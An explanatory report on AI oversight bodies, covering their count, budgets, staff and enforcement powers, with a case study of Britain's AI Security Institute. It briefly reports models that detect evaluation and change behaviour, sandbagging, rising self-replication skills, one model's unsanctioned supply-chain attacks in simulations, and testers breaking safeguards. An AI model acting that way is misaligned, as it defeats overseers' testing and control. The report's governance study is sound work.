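# AI oversight bodies in governments and companies: their number, resources and enforcement powers

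## What makes oversight of AI enforceable?

AI oversight bodies are the institutes, regulators, boards, committees and teams whose stated task is to check the risks of AI systems or of the companies that develop them. Governments and AI companies both run such bodies, and both have added new ones since 2023. The bodies differ most in what they can do when a developer disagrees with them. A few can order a company to hand over documents or withdraw a product, while many can only publish their view and hope the company adopts it.

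Most of the newer bodies focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies mainly sell access to general-purpose AI models, the term in EU law for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test such a model before its release, usually with access that the developer grants voluntarily and may withdraw. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

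### Four kinds of body

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. One example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief by the think tank IAPS, reports that the British, American and Japanese institutes all have a technical role within government, focus on the safety of advanced AI, and lack regulatory powers. AISI can therefore neither compel a developer to disclose anything nor block a release it considers unsafe, as Rost (2026) noted in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six AI governance arrangements.

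A regulator's legal powers apply to companies whether or not they agree to oversight. For general-purpose models, the main example is the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer, and found that the AI Office was the only evaluation body able to act on its own findings.

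An advisory board gives expert opinions to an authority or a company, which then makes its own decision. The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

An internal safety body is a board committee, trust, officer or team inside a company that judges the risks of the company's own models. OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, was one until the company dissolved it in mid-2024. Rost points out that the dissolution triggered no accountability mechanism, because there is no forum where a developer must justify such a decision.

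### Five powers

An oversight body can act on a developer through five powers:

- to obtain information, by demanding documents, data or answers;
- to test a model, with enough access to check what the developer says about it;
- to set conditions on how the company develops, releases or sells it;
- to stop a release or use;
- to penalise, usually with a fine.

A single aviation case shows most of these powers in use. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, used its power to stop operations by grounding 171 aircraft of that type. It then obtained information through a six-week audit of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, which found multiple alleged failures to meet quality-control requirements (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*,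 2024). The agency also set conditions by capping production of the 737 MAX. It raised the monthly limit from 38 aircraft to 42 only after inspectors had reviewed the manufacturing lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In September 2025, it proposed penalties of $3,139,319, the most the statute allowed (FAA, 2025).

The $3.1 million fine was probably the mildest of these measures, since it is a small sum for a company of Boeing's size. A production cap that lasts well over a year restricts what a manufacturer can sell.

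Food regulators can test the products they oversee. When investigators suspected the Californian dairy Raw Farm of causing an *E. coli* outbreak in 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected its premises and analysed 19 samples of its cheddar (Henderson, 2026, *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends*). The FDA also applies such powers to AI in one narrow field, medical devices. It has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use machine learning. According to Rost, it can issue recalls for these devices, require changes to their labels and withdraw permission to sell them.

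In practice, a regulator needs the power to obtain information before it can use its other powers, since it can hardly test or stop a model it doesn't know exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that companies use only internally. A regulator needs facts such as a model's training compute and capabilities to show that the law covers it, but may lack the authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Requiring developers to register solves this problem, and New York's law on frontier models includes such a requirement.

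The power to stop a system is rare in AI law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven.

### Four further tests

A body may hold several of these powers and still achieve little with them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) argues for assessing legal force separately from resources and implementation, because a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it works. This section uses four tests to keep them separate: legal basis, independence, capacity and record of use.

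The legal basis of an oversight power determines who can take it away. A statute binds developers without their agreement, and a legislature has to act to repeal it. An executive decision is quicker to make and to reverse. A ministerial decision created AISI, and by Rost's count its mandate shifted twice in fifteen months. A contract or memorandum applies only to the companies that sign it. Company policy is weaker still, because the company can rewrite it alone. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments, but nobody outside the company had standing to object.

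Enforceability also depends on how a statute is worded. Schwab and colleagues break a duty to report serious incidents into four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that if any part is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice.

Binding powers can also come from outside AI legislation. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez notes that the government neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis, so other developers have to guess when they might face a similar order.

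Independence depends on who appoints a body's members, who funds it and who can dismiss them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. In 1974 Congress cut its remaining ties to the transport department. Internal safety bodies are the least independent, and aviation offers a close parallel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to carry out checks on its behalf, but this authority has not removed the pressure of working for the company they inspect. FAA (2020) alleged that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on such employees in South Carolina. Five years later the FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised colleague to sign off an aircraft the colleague had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could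 meet its delivery schedule.

Government bodies can also lack independence, though less obviously. AISI depends on the goodwill of the developers it tests, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports a concern that such closeness risks regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry, and reduces willingness to enforce rules more strictly. The government's own interests can also interfere with oversight. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which discusses police use of AI, calls for independence both from the companies that sell AI and from officials who have staked political capital on its promised productivity.

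Capacity covers staff, money and technical access. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even skilled private evaluators who rely on voluntary access have reported that developers give them days rather than weeks, according to research cited by Schwab and colleagues. A larger budget solves only part of the problem, because some models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that a model has none.

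A body's record of use is the list of times it has applied its powers, and what followed. The EU AI Office's record began only months ago, in late August 2026, when it sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

### When an unused power deters

An empty record is hard to read, because a power may lie idle for the very reason that companies give way before anyone applies it. Economists describe the choice as a calculation. In the version that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to Indian data-protection law, a company complies when

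k < ρ(F + L),

where k is the yearly cost of complying, F the fine, L the loss of reputation, and ρ (rho) the probability that a breach occurs and that the regulator detects and sanctions it. With an illustrative cost of 100 million rupees, a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, compliance pays as soon as ρ exceeds 2.9 per cent. Penalties of that size need only a small chance of enforcement behind them. The weak point is ρ, which falls when the regulator lacks the people to find breaches.

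If compliance cost ten times as much and nothing else changed, ρ would have to exceed about 29 per cent. A frontier developer that has to delay a major release may well face costs that high. The formula also leaves out a weakness of fines, which is that people can treat them as a price. An order to stop is harder to treat that way. In a well-known study of day-care centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, which *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises, more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as the price of being late.

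In 2011, Congress gave the FDA the power to order food recalls. By April 2026 the agency had used it once, for dietary supplements in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026). The law requires the agency to give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily first, and companies rarely refuse. This pattern is consistent with deterrence, but companies also have commercial and legal reasons to recall contaminated food.

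Raw Farm refused the FDA's request to recall its cheese and disputed the evidence for several weeks before recalling it under protest. The FDA did not order a recall or explain why it hadn't. Henderson reported that members of Congress asked whether the health secretary's relationship with the company had played a part. No finding settles that question, but the next company to receive such a request now knows that the FDA may leave a refusal unanswered for weeks.

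The number of orders a regulator issues is a poor measure of deterrence on its own. It is much more useful to know how many companies refused to act voluntarily and what the regulator did about each refusal. US law already requires such figures for food. FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* must state how many companies the agency formally offered a voluntary recall, how many declined, and how many orders followed. For fiscal year 2024, the agency had no such activity to report.

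Political pressure can lower ρ too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump warned that the EU would face serious consequences. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes campaigners who feared that the first three to six months of AI Act enforcement would shape how the Act is enforced for years.

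Even a poorly enforced law can deter some companies, at least for a while. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits of them. The state comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Yet Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had avoided the tools even without enforcement. These employers could avoid the legal risk by giving up the tools, but a company whose whole business is AI models does not have that option.

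### Enforceable oversight, voluntary influence and visible activity

Oversight is enforceable when a body can use at least one of the five powers against a developer that does not consent. One form of evidence is a legal text that names the power and the consequence of defying it. A case in which a developer objected but still complied is better evidence. Because a single power is enough to meet this definition, it matters which one a body holds. For example, a body that can demand documents but cannot delay a release has enforceable oversight only of information.

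Voluntary influence is the middle case, in which a body without the relevant power still changes conduct because developers choose to act on its findings. The NTSB is the classic example outside AI. It can subpoena information but cannot enforce its safety recommendations. In its first fifty years it made more than 14,500 of them, and by its own count recipients acted favourably on over 80 per cent, according to FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*. Other recommendations went unfulfilled for years. After a deadly subway collision in Washington in 2009, a board member recalled that the NTSB had urged the replacement of older cars years before, and the Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them* listed aviation recommendations that the FAA had left unfinished for more than a decade. The NTSB also has an advantage over AISI because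 many of its recommendations go to regulators that can turn them into binding rules.

Showing that voluntary oversight has influenced AI would require a dated finding, a later change to the model or its safeguards, and some sign that the developer would not have made the change anyway. It would also require a record of the attempts that failed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes a public database of all the agency's recommendations, which marks those that recipients have carried out. Britain has no equivalent for AI. Rost observes that when a developer declines to give AISI early access to a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Successes are therefore easier to find than refusals, and the institute's influence may look greater than it is.

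Influence can be hard to distinguish from compulsion. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the US government's request. Perez classes the delay as voluntary because it was based on voluntary agreements. But the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably have wondered what would happen if it refused.

Visible activity consists of reports, meetings, pledges and appointments that do not change any developer's conduct. For example, a body may publish an evaluation that leads to no change in a release date, safeguard or company policy. Such work may still add to public knowledge, and a report can take years to have an effect, so the label is provisional. It applies to particular actions rather than to whole bodies, since the same institute may publish one report that a developer ignores and another that leads the developer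 to repair a safeguard before release.

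## How many oversight bodies are there, and what money and staff do they have?

A narrow count of oversight bodies includes thirteen AI safety institutes or close equivalents, while a wide count includes well over a hundred government bodies with some part in overseeing general-purpose AI. The institutes get most of the attention, but most of those with a known budget have only about $5 million to $15 million a year. Among them, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to do anything.

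### From two institutes to thirteen

The first two date from November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, launched that April with £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The United States set up its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024.

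The idea spread at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement on AI safety science there and agreed to link their institutes in a network, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. Several signatories did not yet have an institute. Singapore gave the title of institute to a university research centre founded in 2022. The European Commission gave the role to its new AI Office, which it had designed to enforce the EU AI Act.

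The AI Office was poorly suited to that second task at first. According to the think tank CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), the British institute had recruited experienced researchers from frontier developers within three months, while the AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit more than a hundred days after its launch.

Canada and Korea opened institutes in November 2024. India and France announced theirs at the end of January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. Schwab and colleagues also list institutes in Germany and Switzerland, and count eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body by July 2026. Adding the American centre brings the total to twelve. In China, several existing universities and research institutes instead formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, which serves as the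 country's counterpart to these institutes in international dealings.

Many of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute, AISI, the AI Security Institute, which observers took to mean that it would not work on algorithmic bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. Canada's is now the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute.

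The American change altered the remit most, because the Commerce Department told the centre to guard against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. But two sources quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* say the centre's staff still test frontier models much as they did under President Biden.

### Why governments copied the model

Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible for the first institute, said in Seoul that other nations had followed Britain's "call to arms". The dates support her claim, though she had an interest in making it. Britain, Korea and France each announced an institute at a summit they were hosting or within two weeks of one. Founding an institute gave host governments something to announce and visiting governments a place among the technical experts. CFG adds that countries were competing to shape international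 rules according to their own views, which sped up the founding of new institutes.

An institute is also cheap and quick to create. It needs no legislation if it only tests models by agreement, and it can sit inside an existing agency. Korea put its institute under a state electronics research body, and Japan put its own under an agency that promotes information technology. Because these bodies impose no duties, a government can found one without first winning over the industry. The drawback, as IAPS noted in its study of the first three institutes, is that they may duplicate work that standards organisations already do.

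The best reason for creating an institute was the need for expertise. In 2023 few governments employed anyone who could test a frontier model. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) says the signatories wanted a reproducible body of evidence to inform policy. CFG argues that a government should gather information while a technology is changing fast and its risks are uncertain, and should be able to move quickly to active steering once the uncertainty has fallen. In its view, an institute helps a government build the capacity to do this.

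Few governments have followed their AI institute with binding legislation. Korea, which has a binding statute, is the main exception. Elsewhere, the institute has so far served more as a substitute for legislation than as preparation for it. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the British election of 2024, but by July 2026 Schwab and colleagues had found no British law that placed a duty on those developers. When India's technology ministry consulted Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others about its planned institute, it chose to concentrate on standards and identifying risks instead of regulation. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect general AI legislation in Canada, because the government's priority is commercial growth.

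### The bodies that already existed

Institutes are a small part of public AI oversight. In a paper published in August 2026, Schwab and colleagues mapped much of the rest in nineteen countries and the EU. They left out the United States and China because they were studying how governments regulate models that companies build in other countries. The sample includes France, Britain, Kenya, Peru and Taiwan. The researchers chose countries for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the results do not represent the world as a whole.

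The coding worked as follows. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, and accepted only primary texts. A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI, or a sub-class of it such as generative AI. It also qualified if it addressed risks specific to such models, for example loss of human control. The researchers then divided the 101 qualifying texts into provisions, normally one for each section, and sorted these into four areas:

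- assessment of large-scale risks;
- evaluation of models;
- prohibitions, with the monitoring that supports them;
- reporting of serious incidents.

They recorded 205 absences, each for a completed search of an area that found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

The team found 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the 85 and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in EU law and one in Korean law. Ninety of the 136 rely wholly or partly on self-assessment.

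The 22 per cent is a share of text, so a country that publishes long guidance lowers the figure without weakening any of its laws. Guidance can also be binding in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that ignores its central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge favours the EU. The study did not cover national security law, where some of the strongest powers may lie.

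The texts name 144 public bodies, including 53 ministries, 33 sector regulators, 21 advisory bodies and 15 data-protection authorities. Of the 144, 31 were created for AI. The other 113, nearly four in five, existed before they took on general-purpose AI, and 29 of them have never received a formal AI mandate.

Older bodies are more likely than new ones to have enforcement powers. About 69 of the 144 bodies have such powers, including about 65 of the 113 older bodies, more than half. Only four of the 31 new bodies have them: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the UAE, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. None of the ten national safety institutes in the sample has enforcement powers.

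But the older bodies' powers rarely extend to model developers. A financial supervisor can discipline a bank that uses a model, but it has no power over the company that trained it. Its reporting rules also have the same triggers as before, so there may be no duty to report even a serious model failure unless it causes a suspicious transaction, a data breach or a service outage. Britain has twelve binding provisions that affect general-purpose AI, all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none of them applies to model developers.

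The number of bodies is a poor measure of oversight, because a data-protection authority, an institute and a ministry may all have a role in AI without any of them being able to question a company whose model has caused harm. The figure of 144 also omits all American and Chinese bodies and all committees inside companies. A worldwide total would be much higher, but it would measure oversight no better.

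### The network and the proposed international body

When the institutes' network began, the UK government said that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, and make their technical methods compatible. Joint testing is the most concrete result. In July 2025 members ran an exercise to find out how evaluators should test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. It covered cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. This is useful groundwork because two institutes that test the same agent in different ways can reach different conclusions, but the exercise did not commit any developer to act on the results.

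In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as its coordinator. The network is based only on a statement of intent, which gives it no power over developers or over members that stop taking part.

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed international controls on frontier AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries 22 signatures, from leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. It asks companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access, and it asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It says United Nations members should then explore an international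 institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Nuclear inspectors can enter a country because its government has agreed to let them in. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an AI inspectorate could inspect few of them without those two governments' agreement.

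The US government looks unlikely to support an agreement for now. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking one but conceded that the US government opposes international regulation.

In their own countries, the signatories could do part of what they ask for. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, but Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI in Canada, South Africa or the UAE. Leaders or ministers from all three countries signed. For South Africa, the team found no relevant provisions because the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. National laws would not bring in the Americans and Chinese either, but an international institution could coordinate those laws.

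The Paris Call, a French initiative of 9 November 2026, relies more directly on the existing network. Governments and developers agreed to draw on the network's work for a common evaluation framework and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six governments and ten companies among the signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or Meta. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also named Japan as a supporter.

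Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. If the promised repository appears, anyone will be able to see which models have no outside test results, and a developer's refusal will be easier to notice.

Britain did not sign the Nordic call at its launch but has moved a little closer to it. On 12 November, its AI minister agreed with Norway's digital minister to look for ways the two countries' initiatives could strengthen cooperation. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, AISI will also explore sharing its testing practices with AI Norway.

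### Budgets and staff

Some governments announce a yearly sum for these bodies, while others announce a total for several years or a setup grant. The table gives each figure in its original currency, with its date. A dash marks a missing or unclear figure. The last column shows which of the five powers each body holds.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal basis at founding | Budget | Staff | Powers it can use without consent |
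|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | Science ministry | Ministerial decision | About £65 million a year (2026, estimate), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than three times CAISSI's (2026) | None |
| CAISSI (US) | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Executive decision | About $15 million (2026) | — | None |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, with powers from the EU AI Act | €46.5 million for setting up (2024) | More than 140 planned in total (2024); about 40 in the AI safety unit (September 2026) | All five |
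| Canada's institute | November 2024 | Industry ministry | Government decision | C$50 million over five years (2024) | — | None |
| Japan's institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | — | About 23 (2024) | None |
| Singapore's institute | June 2022, renamed May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$10 million a year (2024) | — | None |
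| Korea's institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision | 10 to 20 billion won a year, provisional (2024) | At least 30 planned (2024) | None |
| India's institute | January 2025 (announced) | IndiaAI Mission, with partner universities | Government decision | 200 million rupees to start (2024) | — | None |
| Australia's institute | November 2025 (announced) | Industry ministry | Government decision | A$29.9 million over four years (2025) | — | None |
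| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Coalition of research institutions | Voluntary association | — | — | None |

Reports put CAISSI's 2026 funding at either $10 million or about $15 million, and both figures are right. Congress appropriated $10 million for the year. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, which Transformer says it is spreading over two years. Half of the loan brings the 2026 total to $15 million, but that level is temporary because it depends on the loan. A bill that a House committee considered in June 2026 would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million, the most that the chamber's rules allowed. The sponsors of a wider draft bill had proposed $100 million.

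Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding of the American centre. Based on the $15 million figure for the centre, that is a little under $90 million, or roughly £65 million. The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not state how many years the money would cover, although it did for a smaller grant to an institute that studies AI's economic effects. Spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's yearly budget by about 60 per cent, or by about 46 per cent if spread over four years, to the end of the decade.

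Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the sum to $161 million. That is more than ten times CAISSI's budget for 2026, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the UK total covers an unknown number of years.

The number of oversight bodies is also still growing. The same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It also funded an AI biosecurity laboratory, which this report doesn't count as an oversight body because its job is to use AI to detect biological threats. Lists of "AI safety spending" that include the laboratory overstate what Britain spends on checking AI models.

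The EU figures probably differ for another reason, which is that they describe one team at slightly different moments. On 28 July 2026, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Three days later AP reported that the Commission was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. By late September the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40, a figure that Uuk repeats. AP's wording suggests that the 38 were joining the existing unit, but the September figure makes that unlikely.

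None of them gives the size of the whole AI Office. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it founded the Office, but that number exaggerates the resources available for frontier models because the Office also promotes the use of AI and applies the Act to other kinds of system. The €46.5 million, which the Commission took from existing budgets, exaggerates them for the same reason.

Outside Britain and the EU, the yearly sums are similar. The Canadian, Singaporean, Korean and Australian institutes each receive between $5 million and $15 million at 2025 exchange rates. The American centre is at the top of that range, although it must deal with most of the world's frontier developers and the others have none at home. Britain provides roughly two-thirds of the yearly total in the table, excluding the EU.

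### How the sums compare with developers' money

These budgets are far smaller than the companies' resources. The largest frontier developers now take in tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in the equivalent of CAISSI's 2026 budget in under three hours. Senior researchers at such companies can earn more than $1 million a year. At that salary, CAISSI's budget would pay for fifteen people and leave nothing for computing.

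Governments' own spending shows a similar imbalance. Canada has promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Global News reports that it is investing $1.6 billion, about thirty times as much, in the Canadian AI company Cohere. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because an investment may earn its money back, but the gap suggests that Canada gives building its AI industry a higher priority than oversight.

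The comparison with revenue is mostly rhetorical, because developers spend their income on data centres, sales and training new models, which evaluators don't need to do. The cost of testing a model depends on how many risks the tests cover and how much access the evaluators get, and does not rise in proportion to the company's sales. It would be more useful to compare the number of outside evaluators with the number of major releases they have to test each year, or with the number of safety staff at the developer. Governments and companies do not publish figures in a form that allows this.

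Pay is a better comparison, because the institutes and the developers recruit from the same small group of people. But pay alone does not determine the quality of an institute's staff or work. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because its work was the best.

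The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models in mid-2026 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, which has the larger budget, and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence that funding explains the difference, because the companies decide what goes into those documents and the White House had sidelined the centre for other reasons.

Developers also provide some of the resources. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support Britain's new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the new money for AISI. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and they have value only while the company offers access.

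Legal powers can partly make up for a small budget. A regulator that can demand test results, and penalise a company for false ones, makes the developer pay for much of the testing. Its own staff can then concentrate on checking the results and repeating the tests that look doubtful. An institute without such powers must do the testing itself, with whatever access the developer allows. Forty people in Brussels may therefore oversee more than forty in Washington, provided the Commission is willing to use the powers it has given them.

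## What can Britain's AI Security Institute achieve without legal powers?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded AI safety institute and has agreements with the leading American developers, so its record shows what an institute can achieve through voluntary access. It has found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. But in September 2026 Anthropic released one of its most capable models without letting AISI test it first, and Britain had no legal power to require a test.

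### From access to repair

AISI's work on a model begins when the developer agrees to share it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign a voluntary agreement. Developers can share much more than the finished product. LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, a summary of OpenAI's account, says that for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the company gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and a view of its internal safety monitoring. Anthropic also said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

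The versions without guardrails matter most. If a tester asks the public product for help with a biological weapon and gets a refusal, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The tester can find out by asking a version without the filter.

AISI then measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It also checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on tests of skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. By then it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to break through the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Developers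 can evidently make safeguards much stronger, though the figure does not show how much AISI's work contributed.

When AISI's testers get past a safeguard, they report the weakness to the developer, which decides what to do. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports about safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, enforcing its usage policies more strictly, and further training its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. The two teams tested and strengthened the safeguards in quick rounds.

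OpenAI could also have ignored the reports and released the models as they were. AISI could then have warned ministers or published its findings, but if it publishes against a developer's wishes, it might lose access to the next model.

Some of the AI Security Institute's findings reach the public only after a model is released. On 28 September 2026 the institute published results on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month and customers were already using. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on.

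### How much outsiders can check

The OpenAI case is the best documented because the account gives the products, the months and a minimum number of reports. But the account comes from OpenAI itself. It does not rank the weaknesses by severity, and the number of reports does not show how many weaknesses were successfully repaired.

Official figures are vaguer. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that developers had fixed a "large number" of vulnerabilities before release, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI had identified "dozens", citing the annual report of AISI's former department. The government and the developers both benefit if their cooperation appears successful, so independent figures would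 be useful.

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 models but gives only aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Readers therefore cannot see which developer had the weakest safeguards or which left a known weakness open. There is good reason to keep working attacks secret, because publishing them would give them to attackers, but that reason does not apply to a yearly count, for each developer, of models requested, models received, weaknesses reported and weaknesses fixed.

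The institute probably influences companies even without legal powers. The dates show that changes followed its findings, and testers who see a model without its guardrails can find problems that ordinary outside testers would miss. It is harder to tell what OpenAI's own staff would have found without the institute.

Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, committee chair Byrne (2026) complained that a request to meet in July went unconfirmed until September. AISI then proposed a date when Parliament was in recess.

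### Close to the prime minister

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the science department and moved AISI to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, oversees it. The move gave AISI direct access to the top of government, which it used in November to warn Burnham about the pace of AI development.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not gained the independence the government planned for it. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that soon after Labour took power in 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told technology executives that a coming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, with some distance from ministers. The bill never came, and AISI still has no basis in statute.

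AISI has also become an asset in foreign policy. On a trip to the United Nations in September 2026, Burnham argued that it should play a leading role in AI safety worldwide. That argument gives the government a reason to play down any loss of access, and British officials had to explain one that same week.

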